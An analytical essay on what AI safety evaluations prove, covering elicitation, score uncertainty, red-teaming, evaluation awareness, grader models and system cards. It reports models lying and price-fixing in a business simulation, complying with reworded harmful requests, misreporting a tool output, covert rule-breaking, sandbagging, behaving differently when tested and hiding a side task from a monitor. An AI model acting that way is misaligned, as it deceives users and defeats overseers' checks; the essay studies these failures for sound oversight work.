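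Weak elicitation can also lead one tester to badly underestimate a model that scores much higher when another tester runs it. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for an older version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older version. The two organisations' scores for that version differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

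Practice has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 thirty attempts at each Cybench exercise, which is a much stronger test than one attempt. To look for signs that the model was holding back, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to its report as quoted by Mowshowitz. This check would probably catch a model that refuses openly but might miss one that fails on purpose without leaving signs. The jump from 190 to 427 when Anthropic changed the model's tools suggests that the ordinary setup still didn't bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic's improvement is also weak evidence about other companies, whose elicitation outsiders mostly can't see.

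A benchmark score can also include answers from a model other than the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 on science questions, the system flagged some of them as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of the task. It recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the response. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models both on tasks it had answered alone and on tasks where Opus 4.8 had supplied some or all of the response. A score that includes Opus 4.8's answers may be the right one for a customer, who will encounter the same switch, but it doesn't measure what Fable 5 could do if someone stole it or disabled the filter.

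Elicitation does not always need to be perfect. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation while a model is far from danger, as long as the developer runs the full test well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. It also recommends that developers show that their tools for the model are at least as good as a public baseline. OpenAI did this for o1 by reporting results with Agentless, a publicly known setup for SWE-bench Verified. Following this recommendation takes little effort, and it would have exposed a case like Meta's early.

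### Why 47% is not clearly below 50%

Even a valid test with sound items and good elicitation gives only an estimate. One of Anthropic's autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.6 used 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 50%. The model scored 21.24 out of 45, presumably an average over repeated runs. That is 47.2%, which on its face is below the threshold.

If the 45 problems are a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, another 45 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard formula for how much it might differ, with a score *p* on *n* problems, is

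95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.472 and *n* = 45, the standard error is about 0.074, so the 95% interval is 47.2% plus or minus 14.6 points, or roughly 33% to 62%. The model's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be above or below 50%. Anthropic would have needed about 1,200 problems to distinguish 47.2% from 50% by this method.

The formula assumes that the problems are a random sample and that success on one is independent of success on another. Neither assumption is quite true. Problems from the same software project may resemble each other, in which case 45 problems carry less information than 45 independent ones, and the interval should be wider. Repeated runs average out luck within each problem, so the interval should be narrower if, for many problems, the model succeeds on some runs and fails on others, but they help very little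 if it almost always solves about half the problems and almost never solves the rest.

Anthropic chose these 45 coding problems to indicate a wider ability, and the safety concern is that ability rather than solving 23 particular problems. Sampling uncertainty therefore matters when the score is used as evidence about the wider ability. It doesn't affect the rule as written, because Anthropic set its threshold on these 45 problems and the model fell below it.

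Faulty problems alone could change the result. If three of the 45 problems had tests that no correct solution could pass, the model would have solved 21.24 of the 42 sound problems, or 50.6%. Three is plausible, because OpenAI found serious faults in most of the problems that o3 kept failing, and a model is likely to keep failing hard problems.

None of this seems to have changed the outcome for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic based its ruling on the staff survey, not this test. But reporting the interval next to the score would at least show readers that the test was inconclusive. In its November post, Anthropic itself recommends reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise.

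### From a test to a weapon

Almost every dangerous-capability test is a proxy, since nobody can ask a model to help build a real weapon and see what happens. What a result shows therefore depends on how the proxy relates to the real task. Even if a test measures a skill well, lacking that skill may not be what stops an attacker from causing a disaster.

A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the real task requires success on the proxy. For example, if a person can't produce a virus without knowing how to grow cells, a model that can't explain how to grow cells can't supply everything a complete beginner needs. But the failure shows very little if the attacker could learn this from a textbook. A pass is alarming only if success on the proxy is enough, or nearly enough, for the real task, which is true of hardly any quiz. *Declare and Justify* (2024) therefore argues that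 developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan.

Saturation is hard to avoid because a developer that wants to rule out danger needs tests that are easier than the dangerous task, so that failing the test means a model would also fail at the task. Models pass easier tests first, so such a benchmark will saturate before models become dangerous, and after that it can't show how close they are to being dangerous. If the developer switches to a much harder test, models will fail it, but a model that fails a test harder than the dangerous task might still be able to do the task. The developer needs a test whose difficulty falls between what the model can do and what an attacker needs. As models improve, that gap shrinks and good tests for it get harder to build.

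In biology, much of the disagreement is about laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says existing tests arguably miss the practical difficulties that make sceptics doubt that a chatbot could help an amateur build a working weapon. For example, a model might correctly answer every question about growing cells, but its user could still keep contaminating the dish. Epoch AI was unsure how strong the sceptics' argument is, and thought settling it would probably require trials in which people do the physical work.

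Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with AI models or with the internet but no AI. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. When the researchers pooled results for the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

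The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. Very few people in either group completed the sequence, and the interval for a typical task makes an increase as large as tenfold unlikely. The trial also gives reason not to infer danger directly from quiz scores, since models of that period often did very well on quizzes.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less successful to more than twice as successful. The main endpoint is even less informative, because so few people reached it. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial also provides little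 evidence about people with training, who are the concern at Anthropic's higher threshold, or about later models. It started in mid-2025 and its results appeared in early 2026, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times.

Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 found a ratio of 1.97, but its participants only wrote protocols, while Hong and colleagues' participants had to carry out tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, and one would expect roughly this kind of difference if laboratory skill is the bottleneck.

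Anthropic's newer biology exercises use people with more expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from November 2026. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saves experts a great deal of time, but what they produce with it would still probably not work.

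Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the higher biological threshold, but he wanted to know what number would have changed the company's mind. He also wasn't convinced that the method would catch a dangerous jump in advance. Time saved and feasibility could both rise a little with each model, and neither would necessarily show when a team first gets past the last obstacle.

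### What low and high scores are still good for

A low score can be strong evidence of safety when the model fails by a wide margin at something the harm clearly requires. If a model with good tools and many attempts solves only 2% of a set of sound, basic hacking exercises, it is very unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended network. A few faulty exercises or a modest sample size would not account for the gap between 2% and mastery. The evidence weakens as the score approaches the threshold, and it holds only until someone finds a better way to use the model. When a score is within a few points of the threshold, as it was for Opus 4.6 on the 45 coding problems, the developer should treat the question as open.

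A high score shows that the model can do the tasks in the test, if it didn't memorise or copy the answers. It doesn't show that the model can cause the harm in question, as critics of alarming claims about AI rightly insist. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and has to find a better test or rely on safeguards.

Epoch AI didn't think that Anthropic's biology tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in turning on its ASL-3 protections, because the results made the danger plausible. The same results would have given no grounds for saying that the model was safe.

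## What does it prove when testers look for bad behaviour and find none?

Red-teamers search for failures, choosing what to try next based on how the model has just responded, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks. If they find a failure, they have proved that the model can fail in that way, but if they find none, the value of the result depends on how likely they were to find a failure if one existed. That likelihood depends on who searched, for how long, with what access, and why they stopped.

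Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with an auditor model, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers gave the auditor about 770 scenarios that they thought might bring out dangerous or surprising behaviour. The auditor played the user, invented tools and their outputs, and could rewind a conversation to try another approach. It ran each scenario three times, for a total of roughly 2,400 investigations and 100,000 queries. In a more open-ended search, twenty auditors worked in parallel for about fifty rounds, building on what earlier rounds had found.

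These searches found faults. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs but occasionally complied when they were reworded. In a small pilot with a simulated desktop computer, it gave detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. Some kinds of misuse seen in that pilot were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, so finding no misuse in text would have shown little about how the model behaves when it operates a computer.

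Testers also found bad behaviour when they weren't looking for it. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, ran Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending-machine business to measure its abilities. The model lied to customers about refunds, deceived other players and tried to fix prices with them. Its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profits, which may have contributed.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the time on a set of jailbreak tests for hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether the company has fixed the weaknesses it knows about, but finding others requires a new search.

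Testers stop for different reasons. Anthropic's main audit ended when it had covered its list of scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. A researcher who co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 described a looser rule, under which the team kept testing until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. Under that rule, how hard the team searches depends partly on how confident it already is.

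### How much 1,000 clean trials rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of requests, and each test is an independent draw from the kind of requests that users will send. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

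If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

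The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that completes 1,000 trials without failing may never fail, but those trials can't rule out a rate of 30,000 failures in 10 million requests.

The rule applies to Anthropic's check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, in 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic found no explicit case, so at most about 0.3% of all transcripts from those tests contained one, provided the check would have caught it. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was not openly sandbagging on a large scale.

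The right value of *n* is less clear for the main audit. If a behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate is 0.003% counting queries, 0.13% counting investigations and 0.4% counting scenarios. The larger figures are safer, because queries within an investigation build on one another and three runs of the same scenario are not really independent. But the scenarios were much harsher than ordinary use, where the model may fail far less often. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit was vastly smaller than a full deployment and "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

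An average score can also hide the most serious failures. Anthropic gives the example of one model that helps with chemical weapons 25% of the time and another that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. The two models might get similar, middling scores for cooperating with misuse.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Software engineers faced the problem of very rare failures decades ago. Designers of civil aircraft had to meet a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that a program met such a standard. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time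 *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has even odds of failing within the next 1,000. Even odds of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. The same assumptions give 3/*t*₀ as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, so the two calculations agree.

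AI developers have an advantage here because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes three million a large but feasible number of trials. It is much harder to write three million realistic trials that differ from one another, and to judge the results reliably.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims very high reliability must have strong grounds for confidence before testing begins. A good safety record provides only limited grounds. If a company's last ten models all turned out safe and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will be safe is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but a frontier model is usually more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gives prior expectations, based on experience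 with earlier models and the incentives in training, before the test results.

Repairing a fault can introduce a new one, so Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired system. AI developers often respond to a red-team finding with more training, which may change how the model behaves in other situations. Tests that found no bad behaviour in the earlier version are then weaker evidence about the released model.

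### Attackers choose their inputs

The 3/*n* rule requires tests that resemble actual use. Tests for accidental failures can roughly meet this requirement, but an attacker looks for the rare request that works and then reuses or shares it. Suppose one prompt in ten million defeats a safeguard. Three million random tests would find no such prompt about three times in four, but one that an attacker found would work every time.

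Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could mean that every attack in OpenAI's set works on a random 8.5% of attempts, in which case an attacker needs about twelve tries on average, and monitors get about twelve chances to notice. It could also mean that 8.5% of the attacks always work and the rest never do, in which case an attacker who knows a working one needs only one try.

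For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is how much effort an attack takes. A developer could report how many skilled people tried, how many hours they spent, what access they had and how long the first success took. If ten specialists each spend a hundred hours and fail, a casual user is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon. The result is much weaker evidence that the model would withstand a well-funded group that can keep trying for a year, or thousands of people who exchange tips after release.

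### When the model recognises the test

Finding no bad behaviour is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently in tests. Testers often measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, by counting how often it mentions that it may be in one. Opus 4.6 looked better than its predecessors by this measure. In AISI's results, published in Anthropic's system card, it mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5.

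But when AISI showed Opus 4.6 a simulated conversation and a real one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than the earlier models even though it mentioned them less, so a drop in such mentions is not reassuring by itself. The result also doesn't show that Opus 4.6 makes this judgement when nobody asks, or that it acts on it.

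Anthropic examined whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. It recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, only one of which implied a test, and subtracted one recording from the other to find patterns associated with testing. It then weakened these patterns during the audit. Weakening one of them raised the rate of misbehaviour moderately, to above the normal level for Opus 4.5 but below that for Sonnet 4.5. Weakening random patterns had much less effect.

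The increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Anthropic offers two explanations, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real, and then the audit made it look somewhat safer than it is. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

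In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when Anthropic weakened the pattern of internal activity linked to recognising tests. This is encouraging, but the model may still have recognised them. Anthropic used another model to translate the internal activity into words, and found that unspoken awareness of being tested became less common in the blackmail test but remained fairly common. The blackmail scenario was also one of the company's less realistic ones.

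Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received snapshots of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

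Apollo already had evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the fall.

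Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, disagreed with people who found the Opus 4.6 results very alarming. He thought that the tests probably shared easily recognisable language and components, and that one should expect a model to notice them and act differently in an artificial setting. This is plausible and doesn't require the model to be scheming. Testers can also check it. If Krier is right, models should get closer to 50% accuracy at telling tests from real use as the tests become more realistic. But if a model behaves differently in artificial settings, for whatever reason, its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

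Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic. It gave the auditor a library that included real internal transcripts, code and documents, and used a filter to catch needlessly unrealistic tools and users. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, as OpenAI found when a test showed more bad behaviour than real use did. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than its score.

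Measurements of later models remain hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, but results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra show. It also reported that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, at significant cost, which partly protects it against behaviour that its tests missed.

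### Training and choosing until the tests pass

nostalgebraist raised a different objection to Anthropic's report on Claude 4. A developer runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training, and releases a snapshot once enough of the tests pass. A model that comes out of this process will pass whether or not it is safe, because otherwise the developer would have kept working on it. It might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. It might also be a deceptive model that behaves well until release.

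A flawed model can pass by luck if its developer tests enough snapshots of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every snapshot has a serious flaw and the tests miss it 10% of the time. If the developer tests twenty snapshots and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would probably be lower because snapshots from one training run resemble one another, though training on the test results could raise it again.

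Two of the Claude 4 report's co-authors replied that they hadn't trained the model very hard against the alignment assessment, and that their testers had adapted their methods instead of rerunning a fixed set. When training had drawn heavily on one test, they gave more weight to others. They also thought that if the model were deceptive, testers would very likely have seen signs of it in some earlier snapshot. One of them conceded that adapting the tests doesn't remove the problem, because a team could still keep going until its best methods found nothing. The same co-author agreed that the methods would not be enough for future models that could deceive testers covertly.

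Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims little significant risk from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise for it. Selection can also work against the developer. In its dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot achieved, which makes the company more likely to overestimate the danger than to miss it.

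Held-out tests, which the people training the model never see, can restore some of the lost evidence. If a model passes one on the first attempt, nobody can have trained it to pass that test. But if it fails and the developer uses the result to fix the model, the test is no longer held out. The developer therefore needs a supply of new tests or must use each one rarely. Even if a test is kept secret, the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

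A developer can also check whether its search would find a bad model. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company, then audited them and identified them with help from a human reviewer. This makes a clean audit of Opus 4.6 more informative, because the method can catch at least some dangerous models. However, Anthropic couldn't distinguish some of the saboteurs from merely unreliable models by their scores alone. The saboteurs were also overt, and a model that hides its intentions well would be a harder test.

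Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model's words. In one audit of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. This could have been deception. Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had used that result instead of the tool's output. The misreport was still a fault, but a much less worrying one than deliberate deception.

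Internal evidence has revealed problems as well as explained them away. When Anthropic compared snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found a large increase in internal signs of evaluation awareness during training. The same comparison for Opus 4.6 showed nothing especially concerning. But researchers inspected only the features that had changed most, and they don't know every form that a dangerous intention might take. An inspection that finds nothing is useful additional evidence, because inspections and behavioural tests can miss problems for different reasons, but it still doesn't prove that there is no problem.

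### Models that mark the work

These searches produce more text than any team of people could read, so Anthropic used models to review it. A version of Opus 4.5 ran and scored the main audit of Opus 4.6. For another check, Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and then rated the summaries for concerning behaviour, so it could not flag anything the summaries left out.

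If a grader misses some failures, clean trials are weaker evidence of safety. When it catches a share *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/(*n* × *d*). A grader that catches half of them raises the bound for 1,000 trials from 0.3% to 0.6%, which is a manageable increase. But if the grader never detects a particular kind of failure, *d* is zero for that kind, and no number of trials can bound its rate. This is more likely when the grader and the tested model come from the same family, because they may share blind spots.

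Anthropic took some precautions. In a separate audit with Petri, it averaged the scores given by grader models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 scored at or near the best of the models compared. This makes simple favouritism by a Claude grader an unlikely explanation for the good results. For sandbagging, a researcher read the grader's responses for the transcripts it had flagged. That catches false alarms, but to estimate how much sandbagging the grader missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it had passed.

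Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 extensively in its own evaluation, to debug the testing software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests, and that hurried staff may accept code they don't fully understand. It judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That reason is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped to build. Anthropic's other reason, that its usual training is unlikely to produce such goals, doesn't depend on those tests.

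### Which claims a clean search supports

When testers find no bad behaviour, the result can support a claim about how often a specific behaviour occurs under the conditions tested. It can show that a model rarely misbehaves in blatant ways, or that it does so less often than its predecessor in the same tests. AISI suitably limited its claim about Opus 4.6 to finding no research sabotage on its own set of tasks. It added that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught.

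Broader claims need more evidence than a search that finds no bad behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". That was a reasonable summary of what its tests had found, but it would go well beyond the evidence as a claim about everything the model might do. Finding no bad behaviour also can't show that a safeguard will withstand determined attackers, or that a model which recognises tests has no hidden intention to misbehave.

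Developers can still argue that a model isn't capable of hiding such an intention. One of the Claude 4 co-authors relied on this argument in 2025, but the evidence for it has since weakened. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model that monitors its work and reasoning. Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 still completed the task undetected in only 18% of attempts, and Anthropic concluded that it probably couldn't carry out significant sabotage without often giving itself away. A second test was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape testing before release, but Anthropic had little confidence in the results because it had failed to draw out the model's full ability. It had no replacement test ready.

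## Can a reader check a safety claim from the system card?

A system card usually shows the developer's conclusions and many of its evaluation scores, but it is much harder to work out why those scores led to those conclusions. For the most dangerous capabilities, the reader often has to trust the company that the scores support the conclusion.

The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany each trained model. It would give the model's intended use, the data its makers tested it on and how well it worked for different groups of people. A card for a face-analysis program, for example, would show whether the program made more mistakes with some groups' faces. Companies later adapted the form to justify releasing a model, as *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes. OpenAI's card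 for GPT-4 relied on examples of risks and accounts of how the company had reduced them, and OpenAI conceded in it that the fixes were brittle in some cases. Anthropic's later card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages and linked test results to thresholds and protections.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of what system cards now contain. It summarizes the main findings, briefly describes the training data, and then covers refusals, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in outside material, health advice, false statements, alignment and monitorability. The assessment against OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm begins on page 71.

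### The autumn 2026 cards

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of such documents, lists the Astra card at about 28,000 words. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google published a 14-page model card for that model and a separate 217-page safety report. Someone who reads only the card gets a summary. Anthropic's cards are long, and Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls them "giant doorstops". But for Anthropic's overall view of alignment risk, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 refers readers to the company's August Risk Report, which Anthropic published with redactions.

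Meta has issued cards for several versions of its Muse Spark model, most recently version 1.3 in September. Its report on the original Muse Spark was the most expansive of the eight documents that Samadi compared. Meta assessed the risk before and after safeguards separately. It thought the risk before safeguards was probably high for chemistry and biology, and it considered the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. This separation lets readers see how much of the safety claim depends on the safeguards.

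xAI has changed what its cards are for. It organised xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, around malicious use and loss of control. In the later card for Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities.

A reader also needs to know whether the company tested the model it released. xAI states in its August card for Grok 4.6 that results come from the final deployed version unless otherwise noted. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals and jailbreak resistance without the filters used in deployment, so those scores describe the model alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, as Mowshowitz notes. Using a more capable version makes a test of dangerous abilities more cautious, but using an early version to test honesty would be a problem because later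 training might have changed how the model behaves.

OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model, and did the same with GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 is also dated the day of the launch. Google announced Argon on 30 September. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives 13 October as the date the Argon card was last updated, but that doesn't show when the first version appeared.

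System cards can change after release. OpenAI had logged six sets of changes to the Astra card by the end of September. One corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Another, made six days after the release, added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI deserves credit for dating its changes, but people who read the card on launch day didn't see that warning.

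### Late and missing cards

Developers have not always published a system card on the day they release a model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but had not published a card by 9 April. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The card Google later published had little detail, and the company said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that Google might then skip separate results for specialised versions, which can behave differently from the original. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring because it said the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported.

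xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, about five weeks after Nolan's article.

Companies have since published system cards more regularly, and some now have a legal duty to publish. Google's list includes cards for small, image and audio versions of Gemini, which partly addresses Bankston's worry. xAI's record is less clear. The trade outlet Forkast complained that Grok 4.6 had no formal model card, but xAI has published one, so either the card came out after the launch or Forkast missed it.

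A system card published on release day comes too late for outsiders to influence the release, but it helps them decide whether to use the model and lets them hold the company to what it wrote. Both are harder if the company publishes the card weeks later.

### Following one claim

In its September system card, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 has "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2" ones. CB-1 concerns help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. New weapons are worse in one respect, because there may be no vaccine or detector for them.

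Anthropic's summary supports the claim mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the two models differed only modestly across its tests, and that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It adds that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. To check this, a reader must find out what the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 were. "Several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the others and, if so, whether the remaining weaknesses are enough to keep it below the threshold.

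In one of the tests, which Anthropic ran with both Opus 5.5 and the later Mythos 5.2, experts worked on a scientific scenario with the model's help. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, participants with Mythos 5.2 apparently had 16 hours, or two working days, for work that graders thought would take 15 days without it. By that estimate, the model made them about seven times as fast, but nobody did the work without the model to check the estimate.

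One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Both are presumably harmless substitutes for weapons work. A reader has to trust Anthropic's judgment that they are similar enough to the real task, because checking this would require a full description of the danger, which the company has good reason not to publish.

Anthropic gives fairly specific reasons for its reading of the results, saying that Mythos 5.2 cites papers that are only superficially relevant and overestimates how new a minor variation is. These faults bear directly on CB-2, since someone who wants to invent a weapon needs to know which ideas are new and likely to work. But Anthropic also says that teams had significant operational problems, some of which came from the products and tools around the model. The same model might therefore have done better with better tools.

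The threshold is the hardest part of the claim to check. The highest feasibility score any report got was 3 out of 10, and it is unclear how much higher a score would have to be to cross the threshold. A specialist could use the published evidence to argue that the model is more or less dangerous than Anthropic thinks, but couldn't show that Anthropic had broken its own rule.

Anthropic's claim about AI research is easier to dispute because it includes a number, so a critic can say exactly what they disagree with. The Opus 5.5 card says the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used this estimate to reject Anthropic's ruling on Mythos 5.2. His objection isn't conclusive, because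 METR's figure was for a different internal model and the central estimate was just below 2.

### Strong results without an explanation

In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their dangerous-capability evaluations. It found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe. They also seldom said what results would have changed their minds. (It made a separate complaint about weak elicitation.)

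OpenAI said its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model scored close to the maximum on one of the four tests OpenAI reported, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model only on the cusp.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making such weapons. It published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. A reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was worse than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was better.

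Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison doesn't help much, because Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and a weaker model could still be dangerous.

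More detail in a system card does not necessarily let a reader check its safety claims. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Anthropic's biology and chemistry reporting for Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages. But AI Lab Watch criticised the same card. AI Lab Watch did acknowledge that one set of low scores, from Google DeepMind's hacking tests, suggested safety.

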